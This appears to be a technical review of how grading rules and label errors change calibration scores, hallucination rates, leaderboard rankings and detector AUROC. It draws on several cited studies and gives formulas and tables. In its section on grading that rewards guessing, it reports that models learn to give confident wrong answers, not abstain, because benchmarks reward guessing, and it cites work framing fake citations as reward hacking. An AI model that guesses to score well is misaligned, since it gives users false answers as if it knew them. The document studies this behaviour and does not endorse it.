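Each label error shifts the comparison in proportion to the gap between the two rules' confidence in that answer. Wrongly rejecting an answer helps the rule that gave it less confidence, and wrongly accepting one helps the rule that gave it more.

In one case from the pilot, an isotonic rule assigned a confidence of 0.72 to a correct answer, and the model's own stated confidence was 1.00. With the right label, the squared errors are 0.078 and 0, so the stated confidence is slightly better. Exact match marked the answer wrong, which changes the squared errors to 0.518 and 1 and makes the isotonic rule better by 0.482. The wrong label therefore shifts the difference between the two errors by 0.56, which is twice the 0.28 gap between the two confidences.

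Exact match's errors were all false rejections, so their effects could add up instead of cancelling. A grader's overall error rate doesn't reveal this. Feng and colleagues found one group of answers on which a five-level model judge picked the wrong rule in every run. They then shuffled the judge's scores among answers with the same dataset, model and human label, which kept the same errors but moved them to other answers. The judge still picked the wrong rule in only 8% of the shuffles.

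### When exact match chose the confidence rule

The pilot tested whether such errors change a decision in practice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B answered questions from NQ-open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, then stated the probability that each answer was correct. Using only exact-match labels, Feng and colleagues fitted the corrections on 107 questions and chose the best rule for each combination of model and dataset on another 48. They kept 90 questions for the test. Under exact match, the best rule was a fitted correction in four of the six combinations and a constant in the other two. They had people label the test answers only after fixing these choices.

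The chosen rules were supposed to improve on the stated confidence. On the 141 test answers that people judged correct or incorrect, the rules' Brier score was 0.239 better than that of the stated confidence when exact match supplied the labels. With human labels, it was 0.103 worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166), at 0.220 compared with 0.117 for the stated confidence.

The choice of label changed the comparison by 0.342, and all of that change came from the 48 correct answers that exact match rejected. The identity therefore implies that the chosen rules gave those answers about 50 points less confidence, on average, than the model had stated.

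A system that answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold would lose many good answers this way. The table shows what changes per 100 answers when the chosen rules replace the stated confidence. A threshold of *t* makes sense when accepting a wrong answer does *t*/(1 − *t*) times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. The last column uses that ratio.

| Threshold | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Cost of a wrong answer | Net benefit (95% interval) |
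|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −28.4 | −2.8 | 1 | −25.5 (−34.7 to −16.1) |
| 0.8 | −57.4 | −7.8 | 4 | −26.2 (−46.4 to −1.5) |
| 0.9 | −56.7 | −7.8 | 9 | +13.5 (−26.8 to +61.7) |

At a threshold of 0.8, the system withholds 57 correct answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. At 0.9, wrong answers are penalized so heavily that the extra caution might be worthwhile, but whether it helps or hurts depends on 19 answers with a stated confidence of exactly 0.9. The chosen rules do worse even after correcting for their lower confidence. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that both methods accepted about the same number of answers, the chosen rules let through 17 wrong answers, compared with 11 for stated confidence.

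The pilot is small, with 20 to 27 answers in each combination of model and dataset. The difference has the same sign as the overall difference in five of the six combinations, but its interval excludes zero in only one. The result holds under other treatments of the human labels. Using one annotator's labels for every answer gives a difference of 0.114 or 0.130, depending on the annotator, and counting the 37 abstentions as failures gives 0.134.

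A repeat with 255 new questions gave a weaker result. This time Feng and colleagues chose one rule for all the combinations, and isotonic regression did best under exact match. On 144 test answers, it looked 0.121 better than the stated confidence under exact match but was 0.017 worse under human labels (interval −0.031 to 0.060). The interval excludes zero only if the 32 abstentions count as failures, which raises the difference to 0.051. The two studies are good evidence that exact match makes fitted corrections look much better than they are. It is less certain that those corrections do harm, because the evidence for that comes mainly from the pilot.

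Model judges did better than exact match, though not always. On the pooled pilot answers, every model judge that Feng and colleagues tested chose the same rule as people. On the new questions, judges given only the reference answers made the same mistakes as exact match when ranking the rules, while judges given independent facts ranked stated confidence first, as people did.

Fitting a correction to imperfect labels can still help when the original confidence is poor. In a third test, Qwen3-8B rated the 998 EVOUNA answers from the comparison of graders, and most of its ratings were 0 or 1. Platt scaling fitted to the collection's own labels improved the Brier score under human labels from about 0.25 to 0.208. Using exact match or token F1 as the label would have led to choosing a constant instead, with a Brier score 0.042 worse than Platt scaling's.

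### Stated confidence and token probability

A model's confidence can also be measured from the probabilities it gives to the tokens of its answer. Researchers have long disputed whether this token confidence is better calibrated than stated confidence, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the correctness rule can affect the result. Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets. For each answer, they took the geometric mean of its token probabilities in different contexts, including the bare question and the prompt under which the model had written the answer and stated its confidence.

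Their default grader marks an answer correct if it matches a reference, contains one or is contained in one. Switching to exact match lowered mean accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387 across the 15 combinations of model and dataset they compared. They left out TruthfulQA, where accuracy under exact match was below 5%. The switch also changed the difference between the ECEs of stated and token confidence by 0.181 when they read the token probabilities after the bare question, but by only 0.005 when they read them in the original prompt.

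The two contexts give such different results because the same answers have low token probabilities after the bare question, 0.15 on average, and high ones in the original prompt, 0.73. Suppose stated confidence averages 0.85 and each score is consistently above or below accuracy, so that its ECE is just the distance between the two averages:

| Confidence score | ECE if accuracy is 0.49 | ECE if accuracy is 0.39 |
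|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Token confidence after the bare question, 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Token confidence in the original prompt, 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

With the bare question, a stricter grader lowers accuracy, bringing it closer to the token confidence and further from the stated confidence, so the token confidence's advantage in ECE grows from 0.02 to 0.22. With the original prompt, both scores are too high, so the lower accuracy raises both ECEs by 0.10 and the difference between them stays at 0.12. A stable comparison between two scores therefore doesn't show that the labels are right.

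The stricter rule, exact match, sometimes changed which confidence measure was better calibrated. For three of the five models on SciQ's science questions, stated confidence was better calibrated than token confidence after the bare question under the default rule, but worse under exact match. Kim and Kang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which result was right. Changing the context also affected the ECE comparison more than changing the grader did, shifting it by 0.287 on average across all 20 combinations. Changing the grader had little effect on AUROC, which moved by about 0.03 in either context.

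Kim and Kang then gave the models answer options for SciQ and MMLU, a collection of exam questions, so that grading only required checking a letter. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 96%. The context now changed the ECE comparison by an average of only 0.071, or 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B. For that model, it still changed the comparison by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The smaller average effect may not come from the cleaner labels alone, because the multiple-choice prompts also told the models to reply with only a letter. In the free-text experiments, starting from a prompt that asked for only a short guess had already reduced the effect of context from 0.287 to 0.113.

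### Correcting 28 labels reversed a comparison

Answer keys set in advance can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues compared the confidence of JEV, a cheap judge, with that of GPT-6 on HaluEval, a dataset of answers labelled as supported by a source text or hallucinated. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the dataset's label. People then checked some of the labels, which led to 28 corrections among 240 answers, while the judges' outputs stayed the same.

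| Labels | Judge | Accuracy | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | JEV | 87.5% | 0.176 | 0.413 | 0.070 |
| Original | GPT-6 | 86.7% | 0.245 | 0.524 | 0.123 |
| Corrected | JEV | 95.8% | 0.062 | 0.108 | 0.017 |
| Corrected | GPT-6 | 98.3% | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.010 |

Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the labelled verdict, so lower is better. The Brier scores here add the squared errors for both possible verdicts, which doubles them. JEV does better than GPT-6 on all three probability measures under the original labels, but worse on all three under the corrected labels.

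Of the 28 corrections, 24 were to answers on which both judges had disagreed with the original label. These corrections raised both judges' accuracy equally, but they helped GPT-6 more because it was more confident. Across all 3,000 HaluEval answers, GPT-6 was at least 90% confident in 2,883 verdicts and JEV in 2,491. If one judge is 99% confident in a correct verdict and another is 80% confident, a wrong label gives them squared errors of 0.98 and 0.64, so the more confident judge looks worse. With the right label, the errors are 0.0001 and 0.04. The judges had disagreed with each other on the other four corrected answers, and all four corrections favoured GPT-6.

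The corrected scores are probably too good in absolute terms. People reviewed every answer on which at least one judge disagreed with the original label, but only six of those on which both agreed with it. The review could turn apparent shared errors into successes but would miss nearly all cases where both judges repeated a mistake in the dataset. After the corrections, JEV had only ten errors left and GPT-6 had four. One member of the research team labelled the answers, Claude Fable 5.1 did a second pass to find disagreements, and one of the paper's authors settled them. Li and colleagues present the result as a sensitivity check. It shows that the original labels couldn't support the claim that JEV had better probabilities, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-6's are better.

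### Models with different accuracy

Changing the form of the question can improve calibration even when the model's confidence hardly changes. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, first without options and then with the right answer and three wrong ones to choose from. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies, and its agreement with human graders in a small check had a kappa of 0.82. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 5% to 44% and ECE fell from 0.810 to 0.361.

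Chhikara concludes that answer options improve calibration, but ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout the open-ended test, its mean confidence there was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 80%. With options, its mean confidence was at most 77%. The model was nearly as confident as before but got more answers right.

Stronger models gain from the same effect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, start from a model that gives every answer confidence *c* and has accuracy θ. If it is overconfident, then

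$$\text{ECE}=c-\theta,\qquad \text{Brier}=c^2+\theta(1-2c)$$

ECE falls as accuracy rises, and so does the Brier score when *c* is above 0.5. Two models whose stated confidence is always 100% therefore get different scores if one is right more often. Across 40 pairwise model comparisons, the difference in accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in ECE.

Yang and colleagues propose three ways to control for accuracy. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another reweights one model's answers until its accuracy equals the other's. The third has both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of one from each. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B on TriviaQA, with accuracies of 41% and 72%, the ECEs of their stated confidence were as follows:

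| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, no adjustment | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Questions with the same outcome for both | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Larger model reweighted to 41% accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Both models rate both answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

Reweighting the larger model's answers from 71.7% correct to 41.4% correct means counting each correct answer 0.414/0.717 = 0.58 times and each wrong one 0.586/0.283 = 2.07 times. The smaller model then looks better calibrated. It also does slightly better on questions where both models have the same outcome, but the larger model does better when both rate the same answers.

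In the full study, at least one adjustment reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of the 120 combinations of model pair, dataset and confidence method. Sampling error explains some of these reversals, because only 31 had intervals that excluded zero both before and after the adjustment.

These adjusted scores shouldn't replace the ordinary ones. A model that reports 72% confidence and is right 72% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its answers to 41% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.31, penalising it for confidence that its accuracy justified. Someone deciding how far to trust a model's confidence on a given set of questions needs the unadjusted ECE. The adjusted scores are useful for examining how confident each model is when it is right and when it is wrong, which is closer to what people mean by a model knowing its limits.

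Adjusting for accuracy doesn't remove label error, because the adjustments use the same labels. Yang and colleagues graded TriviaQA by exact match against a list of accepted names. If that grader rejects correct answers from both models being compared, the question counts as one that both got wrong, and the model that was rightly more confident looks more overconfident. Part of the measured difference in accuracy may also come from answer style, as it did for InstructGPT with and without example answers.

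### Code: matching the reference or passing the tests

Researchers can grade code by running it, which avoids rejecting a program just because it differs from the reference. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) judged correctness both by exact match and by whether the code passed all the tests, and called exact match "overly strict". With older models such as GPT-3.5 and Codex, they found expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.09 to 0.73. That range covers different tasks, models and confidence measures, so it doesn't show how much the correctness rule alone changes ECE.

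The direction of the effect is still predictable. Code identical to a working reference will normally pass the tests, so accuracy can hardly be higher under exact match than under testing. Spiess and colleagues found that only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests. Average token probability was therefore overconfident by at least 38 percentage points in this group, and using exact match could only widen the measured gap.

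Other confidence measures can look better under exact match. The product of the token probabilities is the model's probability of writing exactly that text, so it falls as the code gets longer. If a completion has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.95, the average is 0.95 and the product is 0.36. Suppose 60% of such completions pass the tests and 35% match the reference. A researcher would then call the product badly underconfident under testing, where it is off by 24 points, and almost perfectly calibrated under exact match, where it is off by 1 point. The average is overconfident under both labels, by 35 and 60 points.

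Incomplete tests pass faulty programs (false acceptance), and Spiess and colleagues note that some tests are wrong or give different results on the same code. For revisions to existing code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) uses three labels: exact match with the reference, a measure that counts any revision that brings the code closer to the reference as correct, and static analysis, which checks code without running it or comparing it with a reference. A confidence of 70% can match the success rate under one of these labels and be far off under the others.

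Yang and colleagues tried a graded label on programming problems from the APPS dataset, asking models to predict what fraction of the tests their program would pass. Qwen2.5-72B's programs passed 53% of the tests on average, and Qwen2.5-7B's passed 32%. The larger model's ECE was 8.0 points lower before reweighting to adjust for accuracy and 8.5 points higher afterward, so replacing the pass/fail label with partial credit did not remove the problem of comparing models that differ in accuracy.

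A confidence score can also have a low ECE while carrying no information about individual answers. Spiess and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5 on the MBPP programming problems, where about 72% of its solutions passed the tests. Assigning 72% confidence to every solution gives an ECE of about zero but doesn't help anyone find the faulty programs. Even when exact match labels answers wrongly, a constant confidence equal to the exact-match accuracy has an ECE of zero under those labels.

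The Brier skill score exposes such constants by measuring how far a confidence score improves on them:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score}}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

Here θ is the share of answers that the grader marks correct, and θ(1 − θ) is the Brier score from always stating θ as the confidence, about 0.20 in the MBPP example. A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always stating θ. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to token-based confidence on BigCodeBench, using test results as labels. Brier scores improved greatly, but the highest skill scores were only about 0.01 to 0.02. The corrections brought confidence in line with the overall pass rate but added almost no information about which programs would pass.

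## How the label changes a hallucination rate

A hallucination rate is a count of labels, so grading errors feed straight into it. Let *e* be the true error rate (1 − θ in the earlier formula for measured accuracy), and leave abstentions aside for now. The grader flags a share 1 − *a* of the wrong answers and a share *r* of the correct ones, so the measured rate is

$$m=e(1-a)+(1-e)r$$

With *r* = 0.15 and *a* = 0.10, a model that is wrong 20% of the time appears to be wrong 30% of the time. Real errors contribute 18 points and correct answers the other 12. Solving for *e* gives

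$$e=\frac{m-r}{1-a-r}$$

which here is (0.30 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.20. Lee and colleagues use the same correction for accuracy. It is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

As with accuracy, the size and direction of the error depend on the true rate:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged answers that are correct |
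|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.5% | 89% |
| 5% | 18.8% | 76% |
| 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 75% | 4% |

When hallucinations are rare, the grader has many chances to reject a correct answer and few to accept a wrong one. At a true rate of 2%, false rejections add 14.7 points to the measured rate and false acceptances remove only 0.2, so making the grader better at catching hallucinations would hardly help. Measuring a 2% rate to within one point would require an *r* of about 1%.

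A model that never hallucinated would have a measured rate of 15% with this grader. The grader's false rejections also make good models look alike. True rates of 5% and 10% become 18.8% and 22.5%, so a model that hallucinates half as often appears only slightly better. The ranking is still right if *r* and *a* are the same for both models, but they often aren't. If the better model writes longer answers and the grader rejects 20% of its correct ones, its measured rate rises to 23.5% and it ranks below the other model.

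### When the correction breaks down

The correction needs *a* + *r* to be below 1. At exactly 1, the grader flags correct and wrong answers equally often, so its labels carry no information about *e* and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is just below 1, the small denominator magnifies sampling errors. If *a* + *r* = 0.8, a one-percentage-point error in *m* becomes a five-point error in *e*.

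The numerator can also be negative. With *r* = 0.15, a measured rate of 12% gives a corrected rate of −4%, which means that *r* is too high for these answers or that the sample is too small. An error in *r* is more dangerous when the corrected rate still looks reasonable. If the measured rate is 18%, the corrected rate is 4% with *r* = 0.15 and 10% with *r* = 0.10. For a model that rarely hallucinates, the corrected rate depends mostly on *r*, so an interval around it is essential.

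### A real grader

Real values of *r* and *a* come from Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Most of them worked at Vectara, which runs a public hallucination leaderboard for summaries. They tested FaithJudge on 750 summaries by ten models. FaithJudge is a model judge that is given other summaries of the same article with human annotations. People had put each summary into one of four classes, including "unwanted" (contradicts the article or adds unsupported material), "benign" (adds material that is absent from the article but supported by general knowledge) and "questionable" (unclear).

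| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 203 | 27 |
| Benign | 84 | 34 |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 |
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 |

Even with no grading errors, the hallucination rate of these summaries depends on which hallucinations count. It is 53% if only unwanted ones count, 62% if questionable ones are included, and 73% if benign ones are included as well. FaithJudge flagged 56% of the summaries.

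Among summaries that people called consistent or unwanted, *r* is 27/203 = 0.13 and *a* is 74/396 = 0.19. The true hallucination rate in this group is 66% and FaithJudge's is 58%, which fits Tamber and colleagues' remark that FaithJudge tends to underpredict hallucinations. But the formula implies that, with the same error rates, FaithJudge would overestimate a good model's rate, giving about 17% for a model that hallucinated in 5% of its summaries. The error rates may well be lower on ordinary articles, because the test set contains articles on which earlier detectors had often disagreed.

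### Abstentions and the denominator

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines to answer the other 15. The definitions used in published work give at least four different hallucination rates for these results.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives 25 of 100, or 25%. Vectara's main leaderboard counts only the articles that a model summarises, which would give 25 of 85, or 29%. Vectara also publishes the share of articles summarised, because a model could otherwise lower its rate by refusing the difficult ones.

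On the same company's FaithJudge leaderboard, Tamber and colleagues instead count invalid responses as hallucinations, such as when a model fails to summarise the article meaningfully. If invalid responses include refusals, the hallucination rate in the example is 40%.

Leaving correct answers out of the denominator gives the highest rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. It divides incorrect answers by the total of incorrect answers, partly correct answers and abstentions, which here gives 25 of 40, or 62.5%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, similarly divides wrong answers that aren't refusals by all failed responses.

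The choice of label can determine whether two models look different. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on about 3%.

| Hallucination rate | Example run | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong / all questions | 25% | 30% | 59% |
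| Wrong / answered | 29% | 44% | 60% |
| (Wrong + abstained) / all questions | 40% | 61% | 61% |
| Wrong / not correct | 62.5% | 49% | 96% |

*KGHaluBench* itself reports the first row. The third row is 100% minus accuracy, so it doesn't show that one of the models declined to answer many questions it would probably have got wrong.

Changing how the rate is calculated can also reverse the ranking of two models. On AA-Omniscience in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 26% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 22% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and had an overall score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect) of 4.8, so it was wrong on about 31% of all questions and its hallucination rate was about 49%. Haiku seems much safer by this measure. But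 a user who has received an answer has more reason to trust it if it came from Opus, because about 46% of Opus's answers that were graded either correct or incorrect were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's.

The convention that gives 62.5% measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, which is worth measuring, but the rate can rise when the model improves. If the model in the example learned the answers to all 15 questions it had declined, it would get 75 right and 25 wrong, and its rate would rise from 62.5% to 100% without any new errors. A similar effect appears on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, where Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest overall score, at 67. It is therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions, but that is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate is above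 50%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%.

Readers easily mistake one denominator for another. A news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, described the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. The benchmark divides incorrect answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. The model was therefore wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions, which agrees with its reported overall score of 13.

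The grader also has to recognise an abstention. *MedMemoryBench* searches for common refusal phrases, so a model that declines in unusual words counts as hallucinating. Vectara's leaderboard used to treat any response of five words or fewer as a refusal. In its newer prompt, Vectara tells models to reply "I am unable to summarize this text" when they can't do the task. That reply is seven words long, so the old rule would not have counted it as a refusal.

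### Leaderboards that moved

Around the time Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Vectara replaced its test set of 1,000 articles with one of more than 7,700, some of them far longer and more technical. The new hallucination rates were much higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 all scored above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Vectara attributes the increase to the harder articles, which is plausible because rates rose with length and complexity within the new set. But Vectara also changed the prompt, and it now grades with a commercial version of its detection model instead of the open one that Tamber and colleagues describe. Comparing the old and new rates doesn't reveal how much each change contributed.

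Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026, cutting it from 6,000 questions to 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models' overall scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the changed questions, not to a decline in the models. The grader has also changed since the 2025 paper, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna.

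Removing easy questions affects the four rates differently. In the example run, removing 30 questions that the model answered correctly raises the share of all questions answered wrongly from 25% to 36%, and the share of attempted questions answered wrongly from 29% to 45%. The rate that leaves out correct answers stays at 62.5%. It is the most robust of the four to this kind of revision, although it would still change if the new questions led models to guess more or less often.

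The choice of label can also change how models rank. Tamber and colleagues ranked ten models by the number of summaries in which people had found any kind of hallucination. FaithJudge's ranking put 6 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order, and the ranking on Vectara's original leaderboard reversed 16. The comparison somewhat favors FaithJudge, which scored the same summaries as the annotators and was given their labels for other summaries of each article. The original leaderboard used a different, larger set of articles, so part of the disagreement comes from the test set and not the grader.

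### Six kinds of metric

The broadest comparison of hallucination metrics is by Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. It covers 37 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters, five ways of sampling their answers, and four datasets of questions and of dialogues based on a source text. The six kinds of metric were:

- word overlap, including ROUGE-L
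- similarity of meaning, including K-BERTScore, which compares a response with the source text
- UniEval, a set of trained evaluators for consistency and groundedness
- Q², which generates questions from the response and checks whether the source gives the same answers
- direct classification as hallucinated or not, either by Critic, a small model trained on dialogue, or by GPT-4 as judge
- an ensemble of five of these scores

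Two of the datasets, BEGIN and HaluEval, already had human labels. The table shows how well four of the metrics matched them. It gives weighted F1 scores for Critic and GPT-4, where guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. For the other two metrics it gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing would score 0.50, so the two pairs of scores aren't directly comparable.

| Dataset | Critic | GPT-4 | K-BERTScore | Q² |
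|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU dialogues | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BEGIN, Topical-Chat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

A metric that works on one dataset may be no better than guessing on another. Only GPT-4 was clearly better than guessing on all five datasets. Critic did well on BEGIN, which resembles its training data, but no better than guessing on HaluEval. UniEval's consistency score averaged 0.50, the level of guessing, and the ensemble ranged from 0.42 to 0.96.

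Most rank correlations between the metrics were also low, and UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's verdicts on BEGIN. The metrics' poor match with human labels is stronger evidence against them than their weak correlation with each other. Some compare a response with a source text and others with a reference answer, so they can disagree without being bad metrics.

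Some of the apparent agreement was misleading. At the cut-offs Kulkarni and colleagues chose as best for two of the BEGIN sets, K-BERTScore and UniEval's consistency score both labelled every response a hallucination. Most of the responses were hallucinations, so the two metrics were still right about many of the responses that GPT-4 and Critic got right.

These disagreements between metrics can change what a study concludes about models. Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them poor K-BERTScores but good scores from Critic and GPT-4. On the FaithDial dialogues, most metrics showed that instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) reduced hallucination, but K-BERTScore and SacreBLEU, a word-overlap score, showed no significant change. As models got larger, their K-BERTScores sometimes got worse while their ratings from GPT-4 improved. Kulkarni and colleagues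 had no human labels for the responses of the 37 models, so they couldn't test directly which of these trends was real. GPT-4 did better on the labelled data, which is a reason to trust it more, though it is now an old model.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the label changes the models as well as the measurement, because developers optimise models for benchmarks. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

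If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. If the model in the 100-question example guesses on the 15 questions it skipped and gets 3 right, its accuracy rises from 60% to 63%, but its wrong answers rise from 25 to 37. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

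"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some errors to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and expects them even when the training data contain none. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the paper expects the model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions. It argues that later training fails to remove such errors because of how answers are graded.

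Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for an abstention. This is the same penalty used earlier for confidence thresholds, so answering raises the expected score only if *p* is above *t*. A target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula), and 0.9 means 9. They want the established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a model that did well on a separate hallucination test could still be outscored on all the others.

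The calculation assumes a perfect grader. With an imperfect one, an answer passes with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*, and answering pays only if that exceeds *t*:

$$p>\frac{t-a}{1-a-r}$$

With *r* = 0.15 and *a* = 0.10, a target of 0.5 becomes an effective target of 0.53, and 0.75 becomes 0.87. At a target of 0.9, the model should never answer, because even a certainly correct answer passes only 85% of the time, which is too rarely to justify risking a 9-point penalty. A benchmark that sets a high confidence target therefore needs a grader with very few false rejections, or it will teach models not to answer. Under ordinary right/wrong grading, the same grader gives a certainly wrong answer 0.1 points on average.

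Penalties for wrong answers can also make abstaining look too good, even when the grading has no errors. Jackson and colleagues deduct a point for each wrong answer, and calculate that a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half.

In reply to Kalai and colleagues, Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield quoted in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, argues that people accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, and that estimating uncertainty would make each answer more expensive. His claim about users is a prediction, not a measurement. If he is right, changing the benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because customers would still reward guessing.

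A model may guess because its training rewarded guessing or because it can't tell that it doesn't know. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them by experiment, and proposes doing so by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. Results on AA-Omniscience are compatible with either cause. Its prompt said that abstaining was better than a wrong answer, but in 2025 GPT-5 still gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. The lowest such rate on the revised benchmark is now 4%, for a version of Gemini 4. Models can evidently learn to abstain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argued in 2025, but the leaderboard can't show whether they learned to because of a change in grading.

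## How the label changes the ranking of hallucination detectors

Researchers usually rank hallucination detectors by AUROC, which compares each answer labelled correct with each answer labelled incorrect. A mislabelled answer is on the wrong side of every comparison it appears in. The ranking can change if the grader's mistakes are related to the detectors' scores. Otherwise, every detector loses the same proportion of its advantage over guessing, so the ranking stays the same.

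### Errors unrelated to the detector's scores

Let *A* be a detector's true AUROC, *P* the share of "correct" labels that are right, and *N* the share of "incorrect" labels that are right. Suppose also that the grader is no more likely to mislabel an answer that the detector trusts than an equally correct (or equally wrong) answer that it distrusts. Each pair then belongs to one of four types:

| What the pair really contains | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labelled "correct" scores better |
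|---|---|---|
| A correct and a wrong answer, both labelled rightly | *PN* | *A* |
| Two correct answers | *P*(1 − *N*) | 0.5 |
| Two wrong answers | (1 − *P*)*N* | 0.5 |
| A wrong and a correct answer with their labels swapped | (1 − *P*)(1 − *N*) | 1 − *A* |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$\text{measured AUROC}-0.5=(P+N-1)\,(A-0.5)$$

Santilli and colleagues derive the same result, written as a longer sum, in their appendix.

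In the pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact match marked 67 answers correct, and all 67 were correct. It marked 74 incorrect, but only 26 of those were wrong. *P*, the share of "correct" labels that were right, is therefore 1, and *N*, the share of "incorrect" labels that were right, is 26/74, or 0.35. With these labels, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.61, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score 0.57. With containment labels, where *P* = 0.98 and *N* = 0.56, the first detector would score 0.66.

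The better detector still ranks first because the factor *P* + *N* − 1 is the same for both. If *P* + *N* were below 1, the order would reverse. The gap between the detectors has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.035, but sampling error hasn't shrunk with it, so detecting the gap takes roughly eight times as many answers. On a small test set, the two detectors could easily change places by chance.

The factor also depends on the answering model's accuracy. The table varies only this accuracy and keeps exact match's error rates from the pilot (*r* = 0.42, *a* = 0).

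| True accuracy | *N* | Measured AUROC of a detector whose true AUROC is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 82% (the pilot) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.11 | 0.53 |

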